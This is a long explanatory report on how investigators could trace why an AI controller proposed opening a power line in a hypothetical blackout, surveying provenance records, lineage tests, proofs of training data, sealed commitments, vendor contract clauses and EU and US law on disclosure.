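1. *Identity*: which model proposed opening line A.
2. *Integrity*: whether anyone altered that model after its release.
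3. *Lineage*: which other model it came from.
4. *Ingredients*: what data went into it, and how the vendor and the utility processed that data.
5. *Cause*: which ingredients made it likely to propose opening the line.

The usual records identify a model, show whether it has been altered, trace its lineage or list what went into it, but few do all four. None of them establishes what caused a model's behaviour, because they describe only the training that took place, not how the model would have behaved without part of it.

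### An experiment with complete records

*From Behavior to Provenance* (Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues, 2026) tested how much a complete provenance record would help an investigator. Nobody has such a record for web text, so the team used artificial data. A program generated 5,000 small tabular classification problems and labelled each one with how it was made, such as whether the program had deleted some values or planted a shortcut, a misleading clue that happens to go with the right answer. The team trained a small tabular foundation model on these problems and tested it on 22 real datasets.

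They distinguished a problem's label, its influence score, and the change in the model when they retrained it without a group of problems. They measured performance as the chance that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. Removing the 5% of problems with the highest influence scores lowered that chance by 0.013, compared with 0.002 for a random 5%. The effect is small but well outside the spread of the four random removals, which had a standard deviation of 0.004.

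The team then checked whether high-scoring problems tended to have the label one would expect. They used a ratio called lift:

$$\text{lift} = \frac{P(\text{label} \mid \text{score in the top 5\%})}{P(\text{label})}$$

If 20% of all problems contained a shortcut, and 36% of the top-scoring ones did, the lift would be 1.8. When used to explain the model's response to shortcuts, the influence scores had a lift of 1.60. Another method, TracIn, which adds up the agreement between gradients at several checkpoints, had a higher lift of 1.81.

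Bouadi and colleagues removed the highest-scoring shortcut problems, retrained the model, and compared the result with removing random shortcut problems. The difference was 0.030 for the influence scores and 0.023 for TracIn. TracIn had been better at finding data with the expected label, but it was worse at finding the data that most affected the retrained model. The team gives no margin of error for these figures, so this reversal could be chance. But both methods found some shortcut problems that had more effect than others with the same label, which the label alone could not have identified. The model was tiny, and the team cautions that larger models or natural data may behave differently.

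In the invented case, a complete record would show that 120 of the utility's 400 examples open line A, and in which month each one arose. Investigators could use that to identify likely causes, but they would still need the removal test. When the team repeated the scoring under slightly different conditions, the influence scores were more consistent for kinds of problem than for individual problems, with average rank correlations of 0.91 and 0.85. A utility that stores the date and air temperature with each example, so that examples can be grouped by kind, may therefore get more consistent results later with little extra work.

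### Model cards and datasheets

A model card is a short document that a developer publishes with a model. Mitchell, Wu and colleagues proposed it in *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019). It covers the model's developer, date and version; intended uses and uses the developer advises against; conditions that may affect performance; test data, measures and results; training data; and ethical considerations and other warnings. *Datasheets for Datasets*, by Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, proposes a similar document for data. In it, a dataset's creators answer questions about why they made the dataset, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what it is suitable for, and who maintains it.

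The investigators of the line A accident could learn from the vendor's model card whether the vendor had advised against using the model to control physical equipment, and whether it had tested the model on anything like a table of line loads. Both facts are relevant to the utility's decision to use the model. The card's section on training data is less likely to help, because a vendor can write only that the data came from public and licensed sources.

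A datasheet for the comparisons that the vendor's raters made would be more useful, and it should include the raters' instructions. If the raters were told to mark down answers that "fail to help", investigators could test whether they had penalized advice to leave things alone. The utility should also write a datasheet for its own examples. One standard question is whether a sample represents the larger set it came from, and anyone who answered it honestly would have noticed how few examples came from hot afternoons.

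Developers write these documents about their own products, and nothing in the format allows a reader to check them.

### The EU's summary of training content

In the European Union, companies that provide general-purpose models must publish a summary of their training content on a standard form. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) explains what goes into the summary, which has three parts and covers every stage of the vendor's training.

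- *General information* identifies the provider and the model and places the amount of each type of data, such as text or images, in one of three very broad ranges.
- *Data sources* names the large public datasets. For scraped websites, it gives the crawlers, the collection period and the domain names in the top 10%, ranked by how much content the provider took from them. It describes licensed data, other private data and users' data only in general terms. For synthetic data, it names the models that produced it, if they are on the market.
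- *Data processing* covers copyright and the removal of illegal content.

The European Commission's *Template for the Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2025) also has a line for the version of the summary, with links to earlier versions. An investigator could therefore look up the version that applied when the utility chose its model.

The form does not require the exact mix of sources or a list of individual works. Its main purpose is to help copyright holders and others enforce their rights, so the investigators would learn little from it about line A. If the vendor's corpus included an old operating manual with bad advice, the summary would at best list the website that hosted it, among many others. It would describe the raters' comparisons in general terms.

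A data summary's entry on synthetic data could help investigators choose substitute base models to fine-tune on the utility's examples. If two vendors' summaries name the same model as a source of synthetic text, investigators should not treat the two vendors' products as independent.

### Bills of materials

A software bill of materials is a list of the components in a program. It is used mainly in security. When somebody finds a flaw in a component, every organization with a list can check whether it is affected. Accident investigators also need to find out where else a fault is present.

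In May 2026, the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026) published a voluntary list of minimum elements for AI systems. It sorts them into seven groups. For each model, the elements include:

- its name, version, date and producer;
- its known limitations and the model it came from;
- a hash, which is a short code that a program calculates from a file and that changes if anyone alters the file;
- its size, design and licence;
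- the kinds of training it went through.

The records for each dataset include a description, a hash, the sources, the collection and labelling methods, and the software used to make the dataset. Other groups of records cover the flow of data between components and the software and hardware the system runs on.

If every utility kept such a list, a regulator could ask them all to search it for the base model in the line A case. The utilities could then find the other affected controllers within days, without the vendor's customer records, which are otherwise the only complete source for a hosted model. This may be the most valuable use of any of these records after an accident. The software and hardware entries would also help with replay.

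The lists have weaknesses for accident investigation. A utility that uses a hosted model never has the file, so it cannot calculate the hash, and under the G7 guidance the list's author should enter "unknown". The utility's list would then identify the model only by the vendor's name for it, which may not reveal a silent change. The entry on training can be a link to a model card, so any gaps in the card become gaps in the list. No element covers the order of the training data, the checkpoints or the optimizer states needed for the estimates of stage effects. The G7 Cybersecurity Working Group also considered an element for how much a system decides on its own, which an accident investigator would want near the top of the list, but did not include it as a separate item.

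A list is easier to search if everyone writes it in the same format. The two main formats are SPDX and CycloneDX, and both have added fields for AI. SPDX can record a model's settings, training information and limitations, and can link a model to a dataset with a relationship named "trainedOn". sbomqs' *Minimum Elements*, a draft by developers of a tool that scores these lists, shows how CycloneDX can also record a model and its training data. The model is a component of type "machine-learning-model", with a model card attached, and each training dataset is a component of type "data".

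In July 2026 the US cybersecurity agency and its international partners also extended their general guidance by issuing the *2026 Minimum Elements for a Software Bill of Materials (SBOM)*. The Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Joint guidance on minimum elements for a software bill of materials* explains that the new list replaces an American one from 2021 and applies to AI software and to software that customers use as a service. The guidance therefore covers hosted models. WaterISAC's *CISA and Partners Release Joint Guidance* (2026) told water utilities about the G7 list and noted that bills of materials help with incident response.

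### Signed models and signed training steps

A digital signature shows who signed a file and whether the file has changed since. The vendor signs the file's hash with a secret key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. In 2025, the Open Source Security Foundation released a tool for signing models. It hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes.

If the utility had downloaded the weights, investigators could confirm in minutes, by comparing hashes, that it had been running the model the vendor released. A mismatch would need interpretation, because converting the weights to another format or storing them with fewer digits also changes the hash. If the vendor hosted the model, the utility would have no file to check. The vendor could attach a signed statement of the model's hash to each answer. This would record which version the vendor claimed to have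 used, but the utility would still have to trust that claim.

A valid signature shows that a model has not changed since the vendor signed it, but it is not evidence that the model is any good. If the base model had a bias towards action when the vendor signed it, the signed copy would have the same bias.

Engineers can also sign a record of each step in a process. Under in-toto, an existing scheme for conventional software, whoever carries out a step signs a statement that lists the command and the hashes of the input and output files. The output of one step should match the input of the next, so a missing or unrecorded step leaves a visible break in the chain. The utility's chain might run from its control-room logs to the 400 examples, then to the fine-tuning job and the finished controller.

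Investigators could use this chain before they spend anything on experiments. They would compare the hash of the examples file they received with the hash in the signed record of the fine-tuning job. If the two differed, they would know that somebody had edited the examples or supplied the wrong version, and that 48 retraining runs on that file would test a different controller. A similar chain from the vendor could narrow the search by showing that the raters' comparisons had entered training between two particular checkpoints. But a signed statement can be false, and even an accurate chain would not show that the comparisons had made a difference.

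### How complete the records are

Few vendors publish much about their training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no indicators of what they disclose about their leading models. The average score was 41. The table shows the percentage of indicators that each company met in three areas. *Data acquisition* covers where the data came from and what instructions the people who produced it were given. *Data properties* covers the data's size, languages and subjects, whether any third party has access to it, and whether an outsider could reproduce it. *Model information* includes which other models the company used to make the one being scored.

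| Company | Weights | Data acquisition | Data properties | Model information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Open | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| AI21 Labs | Open | 92 | 0 | 75 |
| Writer | Closed | 58 | 40 | 75 |
| Google | Closed | 33 | 0 | 0 |
| Meta | Open | 33 | 20 | 75 |
| Anthropic | Closed | 25 | 0 | 25 |
| Alibaba | Open | 17 | 20 | 75 |
| DeepSeek | Open | 17 | 20 | 75 |
| Amazon | Closed | 17 | 0 | 0 |
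| OpenAI | Closed | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Midjourney, Mistral, xAI | Closed | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average of all 13 | | 31 | 15 | 38 |

Eight of the 13 companies met none of the five indicators on data properties. Only seven named the models they had derived their own from, so an investigator often could not trace a base model's lineage from public documents. Companies that released open weights were not always open about their data, as the scores of Meta, Alibaba and DeepSeek show.

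The average fell from 58 the year before, but this overstates the decline because Wan and colleagues replaced 55 of the indicators, made others stricter, and kept only nine unchanged. Half as many companies submitted reports on themselves. The scores describe models from the first half of 2025 and measure what companies publish, so a company that scored zero may still have excellent internal records that it withholds.

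Companies that sell mainly to other businesses did best, including the top three (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs). Wan and colleagues think this is probably because business customers bear some of the risk and ask for assurances. A utility can therefore expect to learn more by asking a vendor than by reading what it publishes.

The EU's summaries were also scarce at first. Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026), in *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, searched for all the summaries that providers had published by 12 January 2026 and found five, none from a major provider. The number should have grown since, because enforcement began in August 2026 and providers have until August 2027 to publish summaries for models that were on the market before August 2025.

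Smaller developers often publish no model card at all. Blankvoort and colleagues cite a study by Liang and colleagues of 32,111 documentation pages on Hugging Face, which found that only 44.2% of models had one. Documentation also seems to get worse as people build on one another's models. *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem* (Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg, 2025) traced how 1.86 million models on the same site derive from one another, and found that cards become shorter and rely more on templates and automatically generated text with successive derivations. An operator that buys a model several steps removed from the original vendor may find that most of the useful documentation is attached to the earlier models.

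### Checking a claimed lineage from outside

Investigators can sometimes test a claim about a model's lineage, because a fine-tuned model keeps many of its base model's behaviors. Such a test would help if a contractor had supplied the line-switching controller and would not name its base model, or if a regulator wanted to know which other products used the suspect base model.

An early test dates from 2023. Foley, Rawat and colleagues (2023), in *Matching Pairs*, took ten base models and one fine-tuned version of each, and tried to match them up by sending prompts and reading the replies. For every base model b they trained a classifier h<sub>b</sub>, which judges whether a reply looks like the work of that model or its descendants. They then sent a set of prompts P to the fine-tuned model f and chose the base model with the most votes:

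$$\hat b = \arg\max_{b} \sum_{p \in P} h_b\big(f(p)\big)$$

The best version matched eight of the ten correctly, compared with about one by guessing. Looking only for identical replies matched five. The models were small even for the time, and the method always picked from a list that contained the right answer. If an investigator's list lacked the true base model, the method would still pick a model from it, and that model would be wrong.

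Later tests avoid this problem by checking whether two given models are related. *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (Nikolić, Baluta and Saxena, 2025) measures how often two models choose the same next token and compares this with the agreement between models known to be unrelated. In trials with more than 600 models of up to 4 billion weights, the test found 80 to 90% of the true descendants, and 90 to 95% of the models it flagged were true descendants.

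That last figure depends on how common descendants are. Suppose a regulator tests 200 products, ten of which use the suspect base model. A test that detects 85% of descendants and wrongly flags 2% of other models would, on average, flag 8.5 of the ten and 3.8 of the others, so only about 69% of the flagged products would be descendants. The regulator should treat a match as a reason to ask the owner.

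Access to the weights makes the test much stronger. In *Independence Tests for Language Models* (2025), Zhu, Ahmed and colleagues compared the weights of all 210 pairs of 21 open models and correctly identified every related pair. Neither the operator of a hosted controller nor its investigators could run this test, but a vendor could run it on a suspected copy of its own model.

A vendor's training logs can also help test whether one model was fine-tuned from another. Language models tend to memorize text from late in training slightly better than text from early on. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used this to check whether a fine-tuned model's predictions followed the order of its supposed base model's training data. An unrelated model's predictions should not follow that order. In more than 40 fine-tuned versions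 of the open Pythia and OLMo models, the match was too close to be chance in all but six. The method requires the order of the training data, which a vendor has to record during training.

All of these tests establish lineage and nothing more, so investigators would still have to test each related controller for the fault.

### Proving which data a vendor used

A vendor could hand over a dataset and claim that it is the model's training data. Researchers have proposed several ways to check this.

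The most direct is to repeat parts of the training. In *Proof-of-Learning* (2021), Jia, Yaghini and colleagues suggested that the vendor save checkpoints throughout the run, together with the data and settings for each stretch between them. An inspector picks some stretches, runs the training again from one checkpoint, and sees whether it arrives at the next. If the vendor has falsified a share q of the stretches, the probability that k random checks include at least one of them is

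$$1-(1-q)^k$$

If 1% of the stretches of a training run are falsified, about 300 checks give a 95% chance of catching at least one. In a run of 10,000 stretches, those checks cost about 3% as much as the original training, which could still be millions of dollars for a large model. If the vendor has left its raters' comparisons out of a single stretch, 300 checks have only a 3% chance of including that stretch.

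Repeating a training run also seldom produces exactly the same weights, because rounding differs between machines. The inspector therefore has to accept a near match, and other researchers have exploited this allowance to forge convincing records with little computation. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) removed the rounding differences between several types of processor in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, but their largest language model had 117 million weights.

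*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) proposes a check that takes less computation because it needs no retraining. A model predicts text unusually well just after training on it, so the inspector measures how well each checkpoint predicts the data that the vendor claims to have used just before it. If the checkpoint does no better on that data than on similar text it has never seen, the claim is doubtful. The inspector needs checkpoints saved at the time, because the advantage fades, as it did in Speck and Shepard's experiment.

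Unlike both of these approaches, a zero-knowledge proof doesn't require the vendor to show the inspector its data. It proves mathematically that a calculation was done correctly, without revealing anything about its secret inputs. In *Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training for Deep Neural Networks* (2024), Abbaszadeh, Pappas and colleagues produced such proofs for the training of an image classifier with 10 million weights. Anyone can check one of these proofs in about a tenth of a second, but producing it took about 15 minutes for every update, with 16 images in each batch. At that rate, 1,000 updates would take more than ten days. GridSFM, the small open model of power grids, is about the same size as the classifier. A base model with 7 billion weights is 700 times larger, and its training takes many thousands of updates, so these proofs are far from practical for the kind of model in the line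 A case.

If one of these methods worked at full scale, investigators could be confident that the raters' comparisons they received were the ones used to train the model. To learn whether those comparisons led the model to propose opening line A, someone would still have to train it again without them.

### Trade secrets, personal data and sealed records

Vendors have real reasons not to publish everything. They compete partly on their choice and mixture of data, which is partly why the European Commission left the exact mix out of its form. Web data contains personal information about millions of people, and user conversations contain more. Utilities also have information to protect, because their fine-tuning examples effectively list which lines overload when others are out of service.

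IBM met every indicator on training data in the transparency index and still sells its models, which suggests that some of this caution is excessive. But IBM may have less to lose than its rivals. Vendors also have a less respectable reason for silence. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from disclosing their training data.

Investigators do not need publication, however. They need to see the relevant records after an accident and to know that nobody has changed them. A vendor can arrange the second of these in advance with a sealed commitment. It takes a record m, adds a long random number r, and publishes only the hash of the two together:

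$$c = H(r \,\Vert\, m)$$

The code c reveals practically nothing about the record m. Without the random number r, anyone who guessed that the corpus contained a certain manual could hash the manual and look for a match. After an accident, the vendor gives investigators m and r in confidence. They calculate the hash and compare it with the code the vendor published years earlier. If the vendor has altered a single word of the record, the codes will differ.

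The vendor can commit to a whole corpus with a single hash. It hashes every document, then hashes the results in pairs, and repeats the pairing until one hash remains. It can later show that a document was in the corpus by revealing that document and one neighbouring hash from each round of pairing, while keeping the other documents secret. For a corpus of a billion documents, this takes 30 hashes, which total less than a kilobyte.

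In the line A case, the vendor could have sealed its raters' comparisons and their instructions when it released the base model, then opened only those two records to the investigators. In the Toyota case, confidential access produced a result that outsiders could not check. The seal would also address that problem, because a later reviewer with the same permission could confirm that they were reading the same files as the investigators.

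Sealing a record is a convincing answer to the fear of disclosure, because it exposes almost nothing and costs very little. It helps an investigator less than its supporters may hope. A vendor could leave an embarrassing dataset out of the seal, and only the expensive methods for proving which data it used might reveal the omission. The vendor could also refuse to open the seal, or delete the records, perhaps because a person in the data had exercised a right to erasure. Nobody could then reconstruct the deleted records from their hashes.

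A commitment therefore needs a promise to keep the sealed records for a fixed period and to open them to an investigator on request. The utility could start by sealing its own half of the records, which covers its examples, training settings and prompts, on the day the controller goes into service and leaving the code with its regulator. After an accident, nobody could then plausibly accuse it of altering those records.

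## What contracts and laws can oblige a vendor to disclose

A sealed record helps investigators only if the vendor has to keep it and open it on request. A contract can spell out that duty in as much detail as the parties like, but it binds only the companies that sign it. A law can bind every vendor in a market, though lawmakers wrote most of the relevant laws for other purposes, such as compensating injured people or checking that products meet a standard.

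### Clauses that keep a decision reproducible

If the utility in the line A case could renegotiate with its vendor, it would want a clause that fixes the model version by barring the vendor from changing anything served under a dated model name without, say, 90 days' notice. The clause has to cover the weights, the precision at which the host stores them, the serving software and any hidden instructions. Investigators could then establish which model made the decision and replay that decision for as long as the version runs.

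The notice only delays the change, so the utility also needs a preservation clause. If the utility sent a written request after an accident, the clause would require the vendor to keep the base model, the fine-tuned version and the serving software until the investigation ends, and to let investigators use them. The request alone should be enough, because the utility would need this evidence to show that the model was at fault.

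The cost of keeping a model depends on whether the vendor just stores it or also keeps it running. A model with 250 billion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up 500 gigabytes, which costs about $10 a month at two cents per gigabyte. Running it on eight graphics processors at $3 an hour each costs about $210,000 a year if it runs all the time, or about $14,000 a year if it runs two days a month. These prices are illustrative, but a vendor is much more likely to agree to restart a model on a few days' notice than to keep it running.

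A log clause covers details the operator cannot record for itself, such as hidden instructions, the software version, the random seed and the batch size. The vendor could promise to store these details for two years, but returning them with every answer would be safer because the operator could keep its own copy. Investigators could then read the log without the vendor's permission, even if the vendor had deleted its copy.

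### Why depositing the weights does not restore the training history

Software customers sometimes have a supplier deposit its source code with a third party, which releases the code if the supplier goes bankrupt. A vendor could deposit a model in the same way and agree that an accident also triggers its release. The deposit needs to include the base weights, the serving software and the operator's adapter. Somebody should test the package on a few recorded requests before storing it.

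With a working deposit, investigators could replay the August decision even if the vendor had closed. They could also reduce the adapter's strength or fine-tune the base model on neutral examples, and so find out whether the base model already had a tendency to open lines. They could not find out how it got that tendency, because the final weights record only the sum of the updates:

$$\theta_K = \theta_0 + \sum_{k=1}^{K} u_k$$

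Here θ<sub>0</sub> is the starting value of the weights and u<sub>k</sub> is the change made by update k. Suppose a model has one weight, which starts at 0 and ends at 4 after three updates. The updates might have been +3, −1 and +2, or +1, +1 and +2. If the other updates stayed the same, skipping the second would leave the weight at 5 in the first case and 3 in the second. The second update's effect has the opposite sign in the two histories, and someone who has only the final value cannot tell which history occurred.

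To preserve the training history, the vendor would also have to deposit its training data in the order it was used, along with checkpoints and optimizer states. For the model above, one checkpoint with its optimizer state might be 3.5 terabytes. Storing 200 of them would cost about $14,000 a month at the same price, which is small compared with the cost of training such a model.

Security is a better objection, because a vendor's weights are among its most valuable assets and every extra copy could be stolen. The vendor could instead keep the files itself, give the third party their hashes, and let the third party watch any replay. This would expose a substituted model, but the files could still be lost if the vendor went bankrupt and its machines were sold.

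### Audits and supervised tests

A general right to audit the vendor's "compliance" may produce little more than a security certificate. In the line A case, the audit clause would have to name the raters' instructions and comparisons, the vendor's internal test results and its list of known faults. Investigators could learn from these records what the vendor did and knew, but not how the model would have behaved with different training.

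For that, the contract has to oblige the vendor to run agreed tests on its own training data under neutral supervision. The vendor keeps the data and shares only the results. In the line A case, the procedure might go as follows.

1. The investigators write down the tests, and what each possible result would mean, before anybody runs them.
2. The supervisor checks the vendor's files against the hashes that the vendor published when it released the model.
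3. The vendor's engineers find every comparison in which one answer proposed an action and the other advised leaving things alone, and count how often the raters preferred action.
4. The engineers return to the checkpoint saved before that stage. They repeat the stage several times without these comparisons, and several times without an equal number chosen at random.
5. They fine-tune each resulting model on the same neutral examples and run it 400 times on the August input.

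To use hypothetical figures, if the models trained without randomly chosen comparisons proposed opening line A with an average probability of 0.54, and those trained without the action comparisons did so with an average probability of 0.20, the investigators would have strong evidence that the action comparisons contributed to the tendency. The vendor would then know what to change, and other utilities would have a reason to test their own controllers.

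The procedure is practical only for late stages of training, because the vendor has to rerun every stage that follows. For pretraining, the clause should require only searches of the data and tests of saved checkpoints.

Schnurr (2026), in *Information Sharing and Cooperation along the AI Value Chain*, also suggests that a trusted third party could verify information that is too sensitive to give to a customer. Such a party may be hard to find. Ramakrishnan, in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, points out that former employees of the leading AI companies founded and largely staff many of the independent organizations that test models, and that these organizations depend on the companies for access. It would help if the investigation body chose the third party and the contract guaranteed the fee whatever the result.

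| Clause | What it helps investigators establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed version and notice of changes | Which model made the decision | Replay after the version retires |
| Preservation after an accident | Whether the decision can be reproduced | Why the model made it |
| Vendor's log details | The exact input, settings and software | Why the model made the decision |
| Deposit of weights and software | Whether the decision can be reproduced, and whether the base model has the tendency | Which vendor data or method produced the tendency |
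| Audit of named records | What the vendor did and knew | Whether any of it affected the decision |
| Supervised tests on training data | Which late stage of vendor training contributed, and so who else needs a warning | Most effects of pretraining |

### What official guidance recommends and vendors offer

Operational technology means the systems that monitor and control physical equipment. CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US agency wrote with eight partner agencies, advises operators to demand several things from suppliers that build AI into such systems:

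- details of the AI features, a software bill of materials, and information about where the models run;
- notice if the supplier finds signs that the AI can give improper advice or take inappropriate action;
- a policy on how the supplier may use the operator's data;
- an answer on whether the product can run on the operator's premises or without a constant connection;
- the ability to switch AI features off under agreed conditions.

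For cloud services, the guidance also recommends contract clauses on incident response and audits. It advises operators to keep timestamped logs of the AI's inputs and outputs in a form that allows forensic analysis.

The notice of improper advice would be the most useful of these to investigators, because it concerns faults that other customers may share. If another utility had reported unsafe proposals in July, the vendor would have had to warn the utility in the line A case before the August accident. Running the model on the operator's premises would also make replay easier. But the list does not include preserving a version after an accident or keeping training records, and following the guidance is voluntary. CISA and its partners also advise that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in these environments, so a utility that used one for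 that purpose could expect investigators to ask why.

Public bodies in the EU can base their AI contracts on model clauses that a community of procurement specialists updated in March 2025 with the European Commission's support. The version for high-risk systems covers risk management, data governance, technical documentation, logging and audits, and obliges the supplier to help explain individual decisions. These clauses would help a publicly owned utility get information from the supplier of its controller. But if the supplier rents the model from a vendor, the vendor has the same obligations only if its own contract with the supplier contains matching terms.

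*AI and accountability* (2025), a note by the law firm A&O Shearman, warns that a company building on somebody else's model may be unable to get the information and support that its own customers and regulators demand. The firm calls such companies the "squeezed middle". Standard vendor policies offer little help to an accident investigation. For example, neither notice of a model's retirement nor Anthropic's promise to keep old weights entitles an investigator to run the retired version.

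### Bargaining power and cost

A single utility is a small customer for a large vendor and may be unable to negotiate anything beyond the standard terms. Direct cost is probably not the main obstacle. If a supervised test cost the vendor $1 million and one customer in 100 needed one in a given year, the expected cost would be $10,000 per customer per year, which the vendor could add to the price.

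The vendor has more reason to fear the result. A test that found a fault in the model's training would concern everyone who uses the model, and people harmed elsewhere could use the finding against the vendor. The vendor might agree to supervised tests only if the contract limited how others could use the results, and those limits could keep other utilities from getting a warning they need. The operator should therefore insist on the right to tell safety authorities, even if it gives up the right to publish.

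Utilities would have more influence if they bought together or put the same clauses into every tender. A regulator could require the clauses before a controller goes into service, so that no vendor could win a contract by refusing them. A buyer willing to use a downloadable model also has some leverage, because it can preserve and replay that model without anyone's permission.

### What the EU AI Act requires of the operator and the vendor

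The AI Act places its strictest duties on the providers of high-risk systems. A provider is broadly a company that develops an AI system, or has one developed, and puts it into service under its own name. A utility that fine-tunes a vendor's model to build its own controller would normally be the provider of that controller, while the vendor is the provider of the general-purpose model inside it.

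An operator that buys a finished controller can also become its provider under Article 25, as reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 25 Responsibilities Along the AI Value Chain*. This happens if the operator puts its own name on a high-risk system, substantially modifies one, or changes the purpose of an ordinary system so that it becomes high-risk. The original supplier must then cooperate, unless it had clearly ruled out changing its system into a high-risk one.

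The Act's high-risk category includes safety components used in managing and operating road traffic and the supply of electricity, gas, heating and water. A controller that proposes line openings could arguably be either a safety component or a tool for running the grid economically. Railways largely follow separate rules, because the Act lists the EU law on railway equipment among the sectoral laws whose products are, for most purposes, not directly subject to it.

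Article 25(4) of the EU AI Act comes closest to giving an operator a right to the vendor's help. It requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to specify in a written agreement the "necessary information, capabilities, technical access and other assistance" (as quoted by activeMind.legal) to let the provider comply with the Act. Suppliers of free and open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose model.

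According to Schnurr, a supplier might have to share the general content of its training data under such an agreement, along with the quality checks, known gaps and results of bias tests. After a serious incident, it might also have to share information about incidents in other systems that use the same model, which would help investigators find where else a fault is present. The supplier can refuse a request that goes beyond what the provider needs for a specific duty under the Act. No duty in the Act clearly requires the utility to find out which stage of vendor training caused a decision, so the vendor could argue that a supervised retraining test falls outside the agreement.

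Schnurr also recommends limiting the duty to suppliers that have a direct contract with the provider concerning the high-risk system, and letting suppliers exclude high-risk uses in their terms. A vendor that advertised its model for such uses, or knew of them and accepted them, could not rely on the exclusion. These limits would spare companies that don't know where their software is used. But a utility that reaches a model through a cloud company would depend on the cloud company's contract with the vendor, and a vendor could avoid the duty by adding a sentence to its terms. The paper belongs to a series that received support or input from companies including Microsoft, which sells access to models, though the companies are not responsible for the paper's contents.

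Article 53 of the EU AI Act already requires vendors to give companies that build on their models enough information to understand the models' capabilities and limitations, including the type and origin of the training data and how the vendor selected it. A utility can use this information before it buys. However, the Act requires only a description, and vendors do not have to include individual documents or training logs.

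### Logs and serious incidents under the Act

Under Articles 12 and 19, a high-risk system must record events automatically, and its provider must keep the logs it controls for at least six months. Schnurr notes that a provider that reaches a model through the vendor's interface typically cannot access the vendor's logs. In the line A case, the utility would have to keep its own log, but Article 19 would not require the vendor to keep the software and batch details.

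Article 73 requires the provider of a high-risk system to report serious incidents. For a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, the deadline is two days after the provider learns of it. Lawyers could dispute whether a blackout of a few hours is "irreversible". The provider must then investigate, but until it has informed the authorities, its investigation must not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

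Read literally, this protection covers only alterations made in the course of an investigation, so it might not cover a technician who overwrites evidence while restoring the service, as happened on the Cambrian line. It also binds only the controller's provider, which is the utility. Schnurr confirms that Article 73 creates no equivalent duty for suppliers, so the vendor could retire the model the next day unless the written agreement prevents it. However, the Act separately requires vendors of the most powerful models, those it classes as posing systemic risk, to track serious incidents and report them to the Commission's AI Office.

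Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amending regulation postponed them, and it came into force on 27 July 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). The new date is 2 December 2027 for the group that includes critical infrastructure, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as machinery (Council of the EU, 2026). Article 25 is among the postponed provisions. Article 73 is in a different chapter, but it probably has little practical effect until those dates because the rules that define which systems are high-risk are also postponed.

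Controllers already in service by the relevant date can stay exempt from the new duties for longer. If one unit of a type is lawfully in service before that date, the exemption also covers other units of the same type, as long as the design does not change significantly. An operator that fine-tunes its controller every season, or moves it to a new base model, may find it hard to tell when the design has changed significantly.

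### The Commission's powers over vendors

Since 2 August 2026, the Commission has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. It can demand documents from a vendor, evaluate the model through an interface or with access to its source code, and appoint independent experts to help. A vendor that refuses, or supplies misleading information, risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

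This power comes closest of any in the Act to what investigators of the line A case would need. But the Commission can use it only to check whether a vendor complies with the Act or to assess large-scale risks, so the need to explain one accident is not enough. A compliance check might not explain the accident either, because a vendor could follow every rule and still train a model that is biased toward action.

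When an operator builds a controller on another company's model, national authorities supervise the controller and the AI Office supervises the model. Under the Act as adopted in 2024, a national authority that cannot complete an investigation of a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model can ask the AI Office to enforce access. Within 30 days, the office must supply the information it considers relevant. A safety investigation body is not usually one of these authorities, so it would have to persuade one to make the request.

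If the same company or corporate group supplies both the controller and the model, the AI Office generally supervises the controller as well as the model, with exceptions for sectors that have their own supervisors. A national authority can then ask the office to act, and the office has up to four months to say whether it will, according to the Council of the EU. By then, a vendor that retires models on 60 days' notice could already have retired this one.

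### Product liability in the EU

The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law. In a country that misses the deadline, an injured person generally cannot rely on the directive itself against a private company. The directive treats software as a product, including software used over a network, and the maker of a defective component can be liable alongside the maker of the whole product. A claim about the line A controller could therefore include the vendor.

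Under Article 9 of the EU's 2024 Product Liability Directive, a claimant who has presented enough facts and evidence to make a claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence it has. The request must be necessary and proportionate. If the defendant fails to comply, the court must presume under Article 10 that the product was defective, although the defendant can still try to prove otherwise. The court can also presume a defect, or the link between defect and damage, if technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove and the claimant shows that it is likely.

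Only individuals can claim, and only for harm such as injury or damage to private property. Someone injured when a home medical device lost power might be able to use Article 9, but the utility could not use it to investigate its vendor.

The presumptions can also resolve a claim without answering the investigators' questions. If the vendor refuses to disclose its training records, the court can presume a defect and award the injured person the compensation the law is meant to provide. But nobody will have learned whether the fault came from the raters' comparisons, or whether other utilities should switch off their controllers. A vendor might prefer to pay, because disclosure could lead to claims from everybody who uses the model.

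### Investigators' powers in the United States

Under US law, the National Transportation Safety Board can subpoena evidence and ask a federal court to enforce the subpoena. It investigates accidents involving railways, pipelines, ships, aircraft and roads. If a rail controller contributed to a collision, the board could demand the vendor's records as well as the railway's. The board does not investigate blackouts, but the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission can issue subpoenas when it investigates them under the Federal Power Act.

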